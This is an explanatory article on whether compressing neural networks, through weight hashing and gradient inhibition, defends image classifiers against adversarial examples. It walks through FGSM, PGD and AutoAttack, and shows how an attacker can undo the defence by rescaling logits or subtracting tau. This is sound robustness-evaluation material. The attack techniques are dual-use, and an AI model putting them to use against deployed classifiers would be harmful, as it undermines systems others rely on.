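# Compression as a defence against adversarial attacks: robustness, cost and side-effects

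## What do attackers exploit, and what does compression change?

Model compression makes a neural network smaller, so that it needs less memory, time and energy to run. Engineers developed it to fit large networks onto phones, cameras and other small devices. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a network's input that makes the network answer wrongly. *Security Analysis and Enhancement of Model Compressed Deep Learning Systems* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that one form of compression also makes a network harder to attack, because it shrinks the gradients that attackers follow. Other researchers have asked whether other forms also make networks harder to attack.

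### A small classifier and its input gradient

Liu and colleagues worked with a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with brightness values between 0 and 1. Two convolutional layers slide 64 and then 128 small filters over the image to pick out local shapes. A layer of 512 units combines these shapes, and a last layer produces ten raw scores, called logits, one per digit. The softmax function converts the logits into ten probabilities that sum to one, and the network's answer is the digit with the highest probability. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, and adds up the products.

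Training sets the weights by reducing a loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct digit a high probability and large when it does not. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. If the image shows a 7 and the network gives 7 a probability of 0.95, the loss is about 0.05; at a probability of 0.02, it is about 3.9. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The calculation starts at the output with the error signal, which is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer (1 for the true digit, 0 for the other nine), and carries that signal back through the weights layer by layer.

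Anyone who has the network can extend the same calculation to the pixels. This gives the input gradient, which is 784 numbers, each the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel gets brighter. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower the loss on fixed images.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of this change under a stated distance measure. If the network correctly assigns an image x to class c, then an image z is an adversarial example for x when the network assigns z to a different class, the distance between z and x is at most ε,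 and z is still a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1.

The distance is usually one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change all 784 pixels of an MNIST image at once, each by up to a tenth of the brightness range. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, which lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot if the others stay nearly the same. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses ℓ∞ budgets that have become customary: 0.3 for MNIST, and 8/255, or about 0.03, for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. MNIST allows a much larger budget because almost all of each image is either ink or blank, and a person can still read the digit after a change that would ruin a photograph.

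Real attackers need not keep their changes within a norm budget. Someone disguising a malicious program only needs it to run and get past the detector. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm budgets are a highly limited model of real threats, but defend them because a network that fails under a small norm budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Withstanding attacks within a small budget does not show that a network will withstand realistic ones.

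Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that tiny changes to an input can fool a network because their effects add up. Suppose a unit connects directly to all 784 pixels of an image, with weights of average size 0.05. An attacker who moves every pixel by 0.1, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, shifts the unit's sum by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784, or about 3.9. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. Doubling the number of pixels doubles the shift, even though each pixel still moves by only 0.1. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argued that the same attack works on them because designers build them to behave almost linearly, which makes them easy to train.

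### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs information to find which way to change each pixel, and attacks are classified by how much information the attacker has. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the current definitions. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its weights, and can calculate the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can typically only submit inputs and read the answers, perhaps with the network's confidence in each. The attacker can still estimate a gradient by changing pixels slightly and measuring how the confidence scores change, but this takes many queries.

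A transfer attack avoids most of those queries. The attacker trains a separate digit reader, uses its gradients to make adversarial examples, and submits them to the target. This can work because, as Szegedy and colleagues found, networks with different designs or training images often fail on the same examples.

Carlini and colleagues insist that defenders should assume an attacker knows the defence in full. The principle is an old one in cryptography, where designers keep the key secret and assume that everyone knows the algorithm. The assumption is realistic for compressed networks, since anyone who has a phone or camera has physical access to the model that ships inside it. An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the particular defence. If an off-the-shelf attack fails to break a defence, that is weak evidence of safety, because its designers tuned it against other defences.

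### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow and colleagues. It takes one step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and ∇ₓL the input gradient. The sign function replaces each of the 784 gradient values with +1, −1 or 0. Each pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss, regardless of the gradient's size. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this would be the best possible attack if the loss were linear in the pixels. It takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

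The loss does curve, so a direction that is right at the original image may be wrong a short distance away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient before each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any pixel that leaves the budget back to its edge. If a pixel starts at 0.40 with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04, three steps in the same direction take it to 0.44, 0.48 and then 0.50, because the projection shortens the last step. Attackers often repeat the run from several random starting points inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only the gradient of the loss.

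That argument is weaker than it looks because PGD depends on its settings. Croce and Hein blamed the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss for cases in which PGD fails to find adversarial examples that exist. They proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One of these raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other raises a loss made from ratios of differences between logits. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, using only the network's scores and no gradients, for up to 5,000 queries per image. The network fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

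AutoAttack has become the standard robustness test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each defence's accuracy under it, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, proposed it as the minimum test for a new defence. It cannot be more than that because adaptive attacks need careful tuning to each defence and so cannot be automated, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

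### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers report the outcome of an attack in two ways that are easy to confuse. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack changes the model's answer. If the attacker bothers only with images that the model gets right to begin with, then

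robust accuracy = accuracy without attack × (1 − attack success rate)

and the two measures can rank a pair of models in opposite orders. Imagine that the original digit reader gets 990 of 1,000 images right and an attack flips 198 of those. The success rate is 20% and the robust accuracy 79.2%. A heavily compressed copy gets only 800 right, and the attack flips 80. The success rate has halved, to 10%, yet robust accuracy is down to 72%. Anyone who compares a compressed network with its original needs to know which figure is on the table, and how accurate each network was before the attack.

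Liu and colleagues record the network's answer to a randomly chosen image, then enlarge the perturbation until the answer changes or the perturbation reaches a preset ceiling. They count any change from the original answer as a success, regardless of the true digit.

Both figures also depend on the attack. True robust accuracy is the share of images for which no adversarial example exists within the budget, and for most networks nobody can calculate it exactly. Experiments give an upper limit, which a better attack can only lower.

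### Adversarial training

The most common defence, according to *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026), is adversarial training: training a model on adversarial examples that the training program generates as it goes. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed FGSM examples with ordinary ones. Mądry and colleagues wrote the general problem as a single formula:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

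The attacker solves the inner max by finding the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The defender solves the outer min by choosing weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average over images and labels (the E). In practice, training runs PGD on each batch of images and updates the weights on the perturbed versions, which takes several times more computation than ordinary training. If the worst-case loss is small for every image, no attack within the budget can succeed. This guarantee covers only the stated budget and depends on how closely the attack used in training approximates the max.

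### Four ways to shrink the network

Compression works because trained networks contain a great deal of redundancy. The digit reader's last layer connects 512 units to ten outputs, so it has 512 × 10 = 5,120 weights (leaving out a few constants). At the usual 32 bits each, these take 20,480 bytes.

**Pruning** removes weights that contribute little, often those closest to zero. Cutting 90% of the weights leaves 512, plus a record of where they sit. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights wherever they are, while structured pruning removes whole units or filters. *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* (Forcha, Kajekusumadhar and colleagues, 2026) notes that regular hardware has difficulty exploiting the scattered gaps left by unstructured pruning.

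**Quantisation** stores each number with fewer bits. Going from 32-bit to 8-bit values keeps all 5,120 weights but rounds every one, which cuts the layer to 5,120 bytes. Engineers can round after training or let the network adapt to the rounding during training, which usually loses less accuracy.

**Low-rank factorisation** replaces an m × n table of weights with the product of two thin tables of rank r, which takes r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. With r = 4, the last layer needs 4 × 522 = 2,088 numbers. *Frugal Machine Learning for Energy-efficient, and Resource-aware Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a common method, singular value decomposition, which splits the table into components by size and keeps only the largest.

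**Weight hashing** makes many connections share one stored weight. A hash function, a fixed rule that scatters its inputs evenly over a set of buckets, maps each connection's position to a bucket number, and all connections in a bucket use the same value. The assignments take up no memory because the device can recompute them when needed. At a compression rate of 1/8, the layer stores 640 values. *Compressing Neural Networks with the Hashing Trick* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method.

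### Why some expected help and others harm

The hope that compression can serve as a defence rests largely on how little extra computation it would need. Chen and colleagues designed their method for phones without enough memory for the best models, at a time when the usual alternative was to send data to a server and wait. Liu and colleagues call the removal of redundancy a "must-have" step for networks on limited hardware. If this step also protects the network, it does so without the heavy computation of training on adversarial examples, and the model needs less memory. Compression might weaken attacks because it changes the weights, which affect the input gradient that attacks follow. A smaller gradient might mean a weaker attack, provided that the defence is not merely gradient masking, where the gradients become useless to the attacker but adversarial examples still exist close to the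 original input.

Compression could weaken robustness by reducing a network's capacity, the complexity of the functions it can represent, which generally grows with its number of weights. To classify clean digits, a network has to put each image on the right side of a boundary between classes. Resisting an ℓ∞ attack also requires it to put the whole box of images within ε of each one on the right side, which can take a much more complicated boundary. Mądry and colleagues argued on these grounds that robust networks need significantly more capacity than networks that are only accurate on clean images. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) describes the conflict between compression and robustness, and Liu and colleagues acknowledged that their own position was counterintuitive.

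The disagreement depends on what "redundant" means. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) describes a common finding that most weights help a network to find a good solution during training and become superfluous afterwards. This finding concerns accuracy on ordinary inputs. Weights that a network doesn't need to recognise a clean 7 may still prevent it from classifying a perturbed 7 as a 1, and a test on clean images would not reveal this.

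### What has to be measured

The obvious quantity to measure is protection, meaning the robust accuracy of the compressed network and its uncompressed original under the same adaptive attack. Piras and colleagues recommend robustness curves, which plot how accuracy falls as the attack budget ε grows, because two networks may have similar accuracy at one budget and very different accuracy at another.

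Defence overhead is the extra training, inference time, memory or energy that a defence needs compared with the undefended model. Compression can reduce some of these below the undefended model's level, which makes it attractive as a defence.

Attacker effort is the number of gradient steps or queries, the computing time or the size of perturbation that a successful attack needs. Studies report it less often, and counting steps carelessly can mislead. Croce and Hein showed that the loss under ordinary PGD levels off after a few iterations, so a defence that survives 1,000 steps of a stalled attack has not made the attacker's task 1,000 times harder.

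Side-effects are any other changes the defence causes. Vassilev and colleagues list trade-offs between robustness and accuracy, and between robustness and fairness. A defence may also make a model harder to adapt or inspect. An overall accuracy figure can hide large side-effects. If a tenth of the test images are 8s, a compressed digit reader could misread a third of the 8s and lose little more than three percentage points of overall accuracy.

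## How does weight hashing shrink the gradient?

Weight hashing, which makes connections share stored values, shrinks the input gradient indirectly. According to Liu and colleagues, a network with few distinct values ends up with larger weights after training. Larger weights make its answers more confident, and a confident correct answer sends almost no error signal back to the pixels. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the weights directly, in networks with and without hashing, their attack failed far more often than it had against hashing alone.

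### Two hash functions and a short list of weights

Chen and colleagues designed weight hashing for fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. Their method keeps the whole grid of connections but allows only K different values in it, and the device stores just those K values in a list, w. They call the grid V "virtual", because the device never needs to hold it in memory. When the device needs the weight between input j and unit i, it works out

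V(i, j) = w[h(i, j)] × ξ(i, j)

The first hash function, h, turns the position (i, j) into a bucket number from 1 to K, which is the place in the list to look up. The second, ξ, turns the same position into +1 or −1. The results of both functions look random, but each always returns the same result for the same position, so the network doesn't change between uses.

Take a layer with four inputs and four units, which has sixteen connections, and store only four values: w₁ = 0.6, w₂ = −0.2, w₃ = 0.9 and w₄ = 0.3. The two hash functions might fill the grid like this:

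| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | +w₃ = 0.9 | −w₁ = −0.6 | +w₄ = 0.3 | +w₁ = 0.6 |
| Unit 2 | +w₂ = −0.2 | −w₄ = −0.3 | −w₃ = −0.9 | +w₂ = −0.2 |
| Unit 3 | +w₁ = 0.6 | +w₃ = 0.9 | −w₂ = 0.2 | −w₄ = −0.3 |
| Unit 4 | +w₄ = 0.3 | −w₂ = 0.2 | −w₁ = −0.6 | +w₁ = 0.6 |

If the inputs are 1, 0, 2 and 1, unit 1 computes 0.9 × 1 − 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.1. An ordinary layer would do the same sum and differs only in where its weights come from.

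Unit 1 also shows why the method needs a second hash, which assigns random signs. The unit's connections to inputs 2 and 4 both fall into bucket 1, so without the signs it would always add those two inputs together. Chen and colleagues used ReLUs, a common type of unit whose output is never negative, so such collisions would all push in the same direction. Random signs make the collisions cancel out on average. The idea comes from feature hashing, an earlier technique for compressing long lists of words into short vectors.

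Storing four values for sixteen connections gives a compression rate of 1/4. Recomputing the buckets and signs, instead of storing them, saves proportionally more memory as compression increases. At a rate of 1/64, the digit reader's last layer would store 80 values for its 5,120 connections, or half a bit per connection, while storing the bucket numbers would take another seven bits per connection. Liu and colleagues describe hardware that does store the bucket numbers, and in their example the compressed layers take about 20% of the original memory.

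Training works as it does in an ordinary network, but the weights stay shared throughout. Suppose backpropagation sends signals of 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.05 to the four units. Each connection's gradient is its input times the signal at its unit. The training program multiplies each gradient by the connection's sign and adds up the results within each bucket. For w₁, the five connections give 0 + 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35, so the program lowers w₁ slightly, and all five connections change together.

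Sharing weights reduces accuracy surprisingly little. Chen and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on MNIST. At a compression rate of 1/8, it misclassified 1.45% of the test digits, against 1.69% for an ordinary network with as many stored weights. At 1/64 the figures were 2.79% and 6.28%, while low-rank factorisation at the same rate misclassified 28.99%. When they held storage fixed and used eight times as many virtual connections, the error fell from 3% to 1.61%. They attributed this to extra units adding expressive power even when they reuse existing weights. This complicates the argument that robust networks need more capacity, since a hashed network has many connections but few stored weights.

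To find the gradient at input 1 of the example layer, an attacker multiplies each weight in the first column of the table by the signal at its unit and adds the results: 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.18 + 0.015 = 0.325. This takes as many multiplications as in an ordinary layer, and every pixel still has a gradient. So if hashing weakens an attack, it must do so through the values that the weights take after training.

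### Attacks adapted to a hashed network

In a 2018 paper, Liu and colleagues criticised research on attacks for studying networks only as software and ignoring the compression that most of them undergo before running on hardware. Training makes the network with hashed weights φ(W) give nearly the same results on clean images as the network with the original weights W, but nothing makes the two respond in the same way to a perturbation. A perturbation designed for W may therefore be wrong for φ(W), so an attacker should design it for the network that runs on the device.

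They assumed a white-box attacker who also has the training and test images. They adapted two attacks. The first, which they called HFGSM (the H stands for "hardware-oriented"), is FGSM with a gradient that passes through the shared weights. At pixel j it is the sum, over the units i in the first layer, of w[h(i, j)] × ξ(i, j) times the signal at unit i. An attacker who simply ran FGSM on the hashed network would get the same thing, because the chain rule already goes through the shared weights. The new name makes the attack sound more specialised than it is, but it is the right attack to use. (Liu and colleagues also write that tuning ξ sets the compression rate. This looks like a slip, since ξ only flips signs and the number of stored values sets the rate.)

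The second attack, HJSMA, adapts the Jacobian-based saliency map approach, which changes a few pixels instead of all of them. The attacker picks a wrong class, such as 1 for an image of a 7, and scores each pixel. A pixel scores zero if brightening it would lower the output for 1 or raise the total output for the other nine digits. Otherwise, its score is the rate at which the output for 1 rises times the rate at which the total for the others falls. The attacker then changes the highest-scoring pixels, so the budget limits how many pixels change, not how much each one changes.

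HFGSM calculated the gradient only once for each image and then increased the perturbation in that fixed direction. It searched for the right length of a single FGSM step, which makes it a much weaker attack than PGD.

### What the MNIST experiments found

Liu and colleagues ran both attacks on the digit reader and on hashed versions compressed to between 1/8 and 1/64 of its size, with as little loss of accuracy as they could manage. The uncompressed network correctly read 99.29% of MNIST's 10,000 test images, the 1/8 version 99.25% and the 1/64 version 99.13%. Because their accuracies are so close, a lower attack success rate here means higher accuracy under the attack.

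At every ε tested, from 0.1 to 0.5, HFGSM succeeded less often against each hashed network than against the uncompressed one, and its success rate fell as compression increased. The largest reduction was about 30 percentage points. HJSMA showed the same pattern for each number of changed pixels tested.

Liu and colleagues compared each hashed network with the full-sized original, but not with an ordinary small network that had the same number of stored weights. Chen and colleagues had included that comparison when they measured accuracy. Without it, Liu and colleagues' results cannot distinguish an effect of hashing from an effect of having fewer free parameters.

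Liu and colleagues measured the weights to find out why the attacks weakened. The range of weights was about twice as wide at a rate of 1/16 as in the uncompressed network, and about four times as wide at 1/64, where it grew from roughly ±0.1 to ±0.4. They reasoned that a network with few distinct weights needs larger weights to rebalance its activations and reach the same accuracy.

Gradients were also generally smaller in the 1/64 network than in the uncompressed one. Large gradients, defined as those between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1, fell from about 68% of the total to about 19%. The share of tiny gradients, between 10⁻²⁵ and 10⁻¹⁵, rose from about 1% to about 32%.

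### From larger weights to a smaller error signal

The link between larger weights and smaller gradients runs through the softmax function. Liu and colleagues worked it out for the last layer. If xᵢ is the output of one of the 512 hidden units, wⱼᵢ its weight towards digit j, F(zⱼ) the probability that the softmax gives to digit j, and tⱼ the correct answer (1 or 0), then the gradient of the loss with respect to xᵢ is

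∂J/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ (F(zⱼ) − tⱼ)

The part in brackets is the error signal. Larger weights multiply this signal by more, which enlarges the gradient. But they also spread the logits further apart, and because the softmax is exponential, the error signal can shrink far faster than the weights grow.

Suppose a classifier for three digits is given an image of a 7, and its logits for 7, 1 and 9 are 3, 1 and 0. Multiplying all the last layer's weights by two or four multiplies the logits by the same factor.

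| Weights in the last layer | Logits for 7, 1 and 9 | Probability of 7 | Error signal for 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 1, 0 | 0.844 | −0.156 |
| Twice as large | 6, 2, 0 | 0.980 | −0.020 |
| Four times as large | 12, 4, 0 | 0.9997 | −0.0003 |

From the first row to the last, the weights grow by a factor of four and the error signal shrinks by a factor of more than 450, so the gradient that enters the rest of the network is about a hundred times smaller. The gradients further back, all the way to the pixels, shrink in proportion unless the weights in the earlier layers have also grown, which would offset some of the reduction.

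The argument holds only if the network classifies the image correctly. If the true answer had been 1, the same enlargement would have made the network more confident in its mistake, and the error signal would have grown towards its maximum. This hardly matters for the defence, since an attacker doesn't need to attack an image that the network already misclassifies.

Liu and colleagues suggest that larger weights "possibly" strengthen the right output and that the gradient is "possibly" reduced. They measured larger weights and smaller gradients, but did not report the logits or probabilities that would link the two. Smaller gradients also do not by themselves explain resistance to FGSM, because FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient. A gradient of 10⁻²⁰ moves a pixel as far as a gradient of 1 unless rounding has erased it or corrupted its sign.

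### Gradient inhibition

Hashing enlarges weights as a by-product, and it does not enlarge all of them. Liu and colleagues blamed this for its limited effect, and proposed enlarging every weight on purpose. They called the method gradient inhibition:

w ← w + τ · sign(w)

The inhibition coefficient τ is a small positive constant that is added to each positive weight and subtracted from each negative one. With τ = 0.1, a weight of 0.05 becomes 0.15 and a weight of −0.02 becomes −0.12. This takes one pass over a trained network and no further training. Liu and colleagues usually changed only the last fully connected layer, which has relatively few weights and the most direct influence on the output.

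A very small τ can have a large effect because the changes add up across the layer. Suppose an image of a 7 activates 100 of the 512 hidden units, each with an output of 5. Of these 100 units, 80 have a positive weight towards the digit 7 and 20 a negative one, while 40 have a positive weight towards the digit 1 and 60 a negative one. With τ = 0.01, the logit for 7 rises by 0.01 × 5 × (80 − 20) = 3 and the logit for 1 falls by 1. The gap widens by 4, so the probability of a 1 shrinks about 55-fold (e⁴ ≈ 55). With τ = 0.1, the gap widens by 40, which divides that probability by more than 10¹⁷.

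The measurements showed the same pattern. At τ = 0.01, the gradients of an uncompressed MNIST network were already much smaller than those of the 1/64 hashed network, although the hashed network's weights had spread out far more. As τ increased, most gradients approached zero. This result supports the softmax explanation more strongly than the hashing experiments do, because only the weights changed. It also suggests that the overall range of the weights matters less than whether each weight moves in a direction that widens the gaps between logits.

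| Networks | Images | Attack success before | Attack success with gradient inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed networks, average | MNIST | 87.99% | 4.77% |
| Uncompressed network | MNIST | 95.81% | 1.24% |
| Four uncompressed networks, average | CIFAR-10 | 86.74% | 4.64% |

The MNIST results use τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5. The CIFAR-10 networks had between four and thirteen convolutional layers, and the largest was VGG-16. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on clean images stayed about the same for τ between 0.1 and 0.5. If the last layer's weights all lie within ±0.1, as those of the uncompressed MNIST network roughly did, then τ = 0.5 gives every weight a magnitude between 0.5 and 0.6. The layer then keeps little more than the sign of each weight, which is apparently almost enough to classify clean images as accurately as before.

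Compression contributes little to these figures. Gradient inhibition worked best on the uncompressed MNIST network. Liu and colleagues noted that the hashed networks showed some resistance to gradient inhibition, though attack success still ended below 10% at every compression rate. The CIFAR-10 networks were not hashed. By the paper's numbers, an engineer who wanted only the lowest success rate under this attack would enlarge the original network's weights without hashing them.

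The size of the budget also limits what the MNIST figures can show. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network can give that grey image only one label, which is wrong for every digit but one. Adversarial examples within the budget therefore exist for about 90% of the images, whatever the network, and a success rate of 4.77% means that HFGSM missed most of them.

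Liu and colleagues tested gradient inhibition only against FGSM and HFGSM, and did not repeat the saliency-map attack. Wang, Wang and colleagues soon adapted the idea in *Defending DNN Adversarial Attacks with Pruning and Logits Augmentation*. They pruned a network and then multiplied the weights of its last layer by τ instead of adding to them. Multiplication is simpler to analyse because, if the layer's constants grow by the same factor, the logits keep their order and the network classifies every image, adversarial or not, exactly as before.

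### The "invisible shield" and the defensive hash classifier

Wujie Wen, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, later led a project funded by the US National Science Foundation from September 2018 to August 2020. The project's title was a question about whether compression could "universally" harden neural networks against adversarial attacks, and it called such a defence an "invisible shield". In *EAGER*, a poster about the project, Wen (2019) divided the shield into two parts. The first compressed the inputs, for example with a form of JPEG compression designed to counter adversarial examples. The second compressed the network itself, and the poster listed the 2018 paper under this part.

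The project's abstract on CPS-VO's *EAGER* page also promised "novel gradient masking/obfuscating methods without involving retraining". This was unusual, because *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had called gradient masking an incomplete defence seven months before the project began.

In the abstract of *Model Compression Hardens Deep Neural Networks*, Liu and Wen (2021) name two conditions for resisting attacks, a "defensive decision boundary" and a "small gradient". Their defence uses hash compression to rebuild the network as a "defensive hash classifier", presumably to supply the boundary. It also uses gradient inhibition methods, which suppress and randomise the gradient without retraining.

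The two conditions make sense as defences against different attackers. A transfer attack never uses the target's gradient, so shrinking that gradient cannot stop it. To resist it, the target's decision boundary must differ from that of the network on which the attacker built the examples. A white-box attacker does use the gradient, and randomising it makes the attack harder in a second way, beyond the gradient's small size. If the defence makes a random choice each time the network runs, calculating the gradient twice for the same image gives two different results, and a step based on either may go the wrong way.

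Liu and Wen report that they tested the combined defence in ordinary white-box, "strong adaptive white-box" and black-box settings, and that it "can enormously decrease the attack success rate" of various attacks. The claim about adaptive attacks goes well beyond the 2018 paper, which tested inhibition only with single-step attacks. The abstract gives no success rates or budgets and does not describe the adaptive attacks. The strength of the claim depends on those attacks, particularly on whether they were designed to work around a gradient that is small, random or both.

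## Does a smaller gradient make a model harder to attack?

A smaller input gradient does not by itself make a model harder to attack. Multiplying a network's logits by a constant can shrink the gradient arbitrarily without changing which inputs are adversarial. Gradient-based attacks then fail because of numerical rounding, and an attacker who has the weights can undo the scaling by dividing the logits by the same constant. The clearest evidence comes from binary networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1. Gradient inhibition, which increases the magnitude of every weight by a constant τ, pushes a network's last layer towards this binary form.

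### The error signal and the Jacobian

The input gradient is the product of two factors:

∇ₓL = (p − y) · J

The first factor is the error signal, the predicted probabilities p minus the correct answer y. The second, J, is the Jacobian of the logits, with a row for each class and a column for each pixel. Each entry is the rate at which that class's logit changes as that pixel gets brighter. A gradient-based attack needs usable values from both factors.

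With two classes the product is easy to work out. Suppose a network that tells 7s from 1s gives an image of a 7 the logits 3 and 1. The gap between them, g, is 2. The error signal has the same size for both classes, 1/(1 + eᵍ), and is negative for the 7 and positive for the 1. The gradient at pixel j is therefore

1/(1 + eᵍ) × (J₁ⱼ − J₇ⱼ)

where J₁ⱼ and J₇ⱼ are the Jacobian's entries for the two digits. If someone multiplies both logits by a constant β, the Jacobian grows by a factor of β. The gap grows by β too, but it sits in an exponent, so the error signal collapses.

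| β | Logits for 7 and 1 | Gap | Error signal | Error signal × β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 30, 10 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 60 | 180, 60 | 120 | 8 × 10⁻⁵³ | 5 × 10⁻⁵¹ |

The smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the value in the last row as zero. FGSM uses the sign of each gradient value to change the image, and the sign of zero is zero. The attack therefore returns the original image, and the experimenter records a successful defence.

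Rounding causes problems well before the gradient reaches zero. A 32-bit number cannot distinguish 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ from 1, so once the logit gap passes about 17, the computer rounds the probability of the 7 to exactly 1 and its error signal to exactly 0. The error signal for the 1 stays nonzero, because 2 × 10⁻⁹ can be stored when it isn't subtracted from 1. FGSM then uses a direction that raises the logit for 1 but ignores the logit for 7, which is worse than the true direction.

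Rounding may explain some of the benefit that Liu and colleagues credited to hashing. In their most compressed network, about a third of the gradients lay between 10⁻²⁵ and 10⁻¹⁵. If the Jacobian's entries are of ordinary size, gradients that small imply gaps of roughly 35 to 58, well within the range where rounding makes the gradient's direction unreliable.

### What multiplying the logits leaves alone

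Multiplying the logits by β does not move the decision boundary, because the network's answer changes where the gap between the logits is zero, and β times zero is still zero. The nearest adversarial example to any image is therefore as close as it was before.

A rough formula shows which quantity does matter. If the network behaves almost linearly around the image, an attacker who may move each pixel by ε can reduce the gap by at most ε times the sum, over all pixels, of |J₇ⱼ − J₁ⱼ|. The attack therefore needs a budget of about

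ε ≈ gap ÷ Σⱼ |J₇ⱼ − J₁ⱼ|

The attack budget needed is the gap divided by the sum, so a gap of 2 and a sum of 25 give 0.08. Multiplying the logits by 60 gives 120 ÷ 1,500, which is also 0.08. To protect the image, a defence would have to raise this ratio, for instance by reducing the sum to 10 while the gap stayed at 2, which would make the necessary budget 0.2. The size of the loss gradient depends on both this ratio and how far the softmax has saturated, so it is a poor guide to robustness.

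An attacker who has the weights can divide the logits by 60 before the softmax, which restores the error signal of 0.12 and the gradient's original direction. The attacker divides them only in their own calculation, but the resulting adversarial images also work on the deployed network, because the division doesn't change the predicted class of any image.

### Gradient inhibition under the same test

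Gradient inhibition does more than scale the logits. It replaces each weight w with w + τ · sign(w), so the new logits are the old ones plus τ times the logits of a binary layer that keeps only the sign of each weight. This can move the boundary a little, but when τ is as large as the weights, the binary part dominates. In the earlier example of an image of a 7, τ = 0.1 added 40 to the gap between the 7 and the 1, which is more than enough that the 7's probability rounds to 1.

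An attacker can easily respond by dividing the logits by a constant or by removing the defence. Inhibition never changes a weight's sign, so an attacker can reverse it by subtracting τ from each weight's magnitude. With τ = 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.15 was originally 0.05, and a weight of −0.12 was −0.02. The attacker can estimate τ from the weights, since no weight in the layer is smaller than τ in magnitude and the smallest of 5,120 weights will be very close to it. Attacks on the recovered network ought to transfer well, because it shares every other layer with the defended one. Carlini and colleagues recommend the undefended baseline as a source for transfer attacks. They also say that if a defence relies on keeping a value secret, the defender must be able to replace that value easily, and an attacker who queries the model must not be able to work it out. In a white-box test, τ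 would not meet this standard because anyone can read it off the weights.

On MNIST, a budget of ε = 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image uniformly grey. Always submitting that grey image would succeed about 90% of the time, without gradients or access to the weights. The gradient attack averaged only 4.77% against the hashed networks with gradient inhibition. This low success rate reflects a weakness in the attack, so it can't be used to judge how many adversarial examples remain.

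### What happened when the attack changed

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on enlarging the last layer, in the paper that proposed it. They ran several attacks on a pruned network and on the same pruned network with its last layer's weights multiplied. The difference between the two columns for each dataset is the effect of the multiplication.

| Attack (success rate) | MNIST, pruned | MNIST, pruned and multiplied | CIFAR-10, pruned | CIFAR-10, pruned and multiplied |
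|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, any wrong class, ε = 0.25 | 20.2% | 1.1% | 80.9% | 25.0% |
| FGSM, chosen wrong class, ε = 0.25 | 4.04% | 3.87% | 10.1% | 11.16% |
| Multi-step FGSM, chosen wrong class, ε = 0.25 | 31.26% | 21.12% | 19.3% | 41.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.97% | 95.93% | 85.0% | 83.9% |

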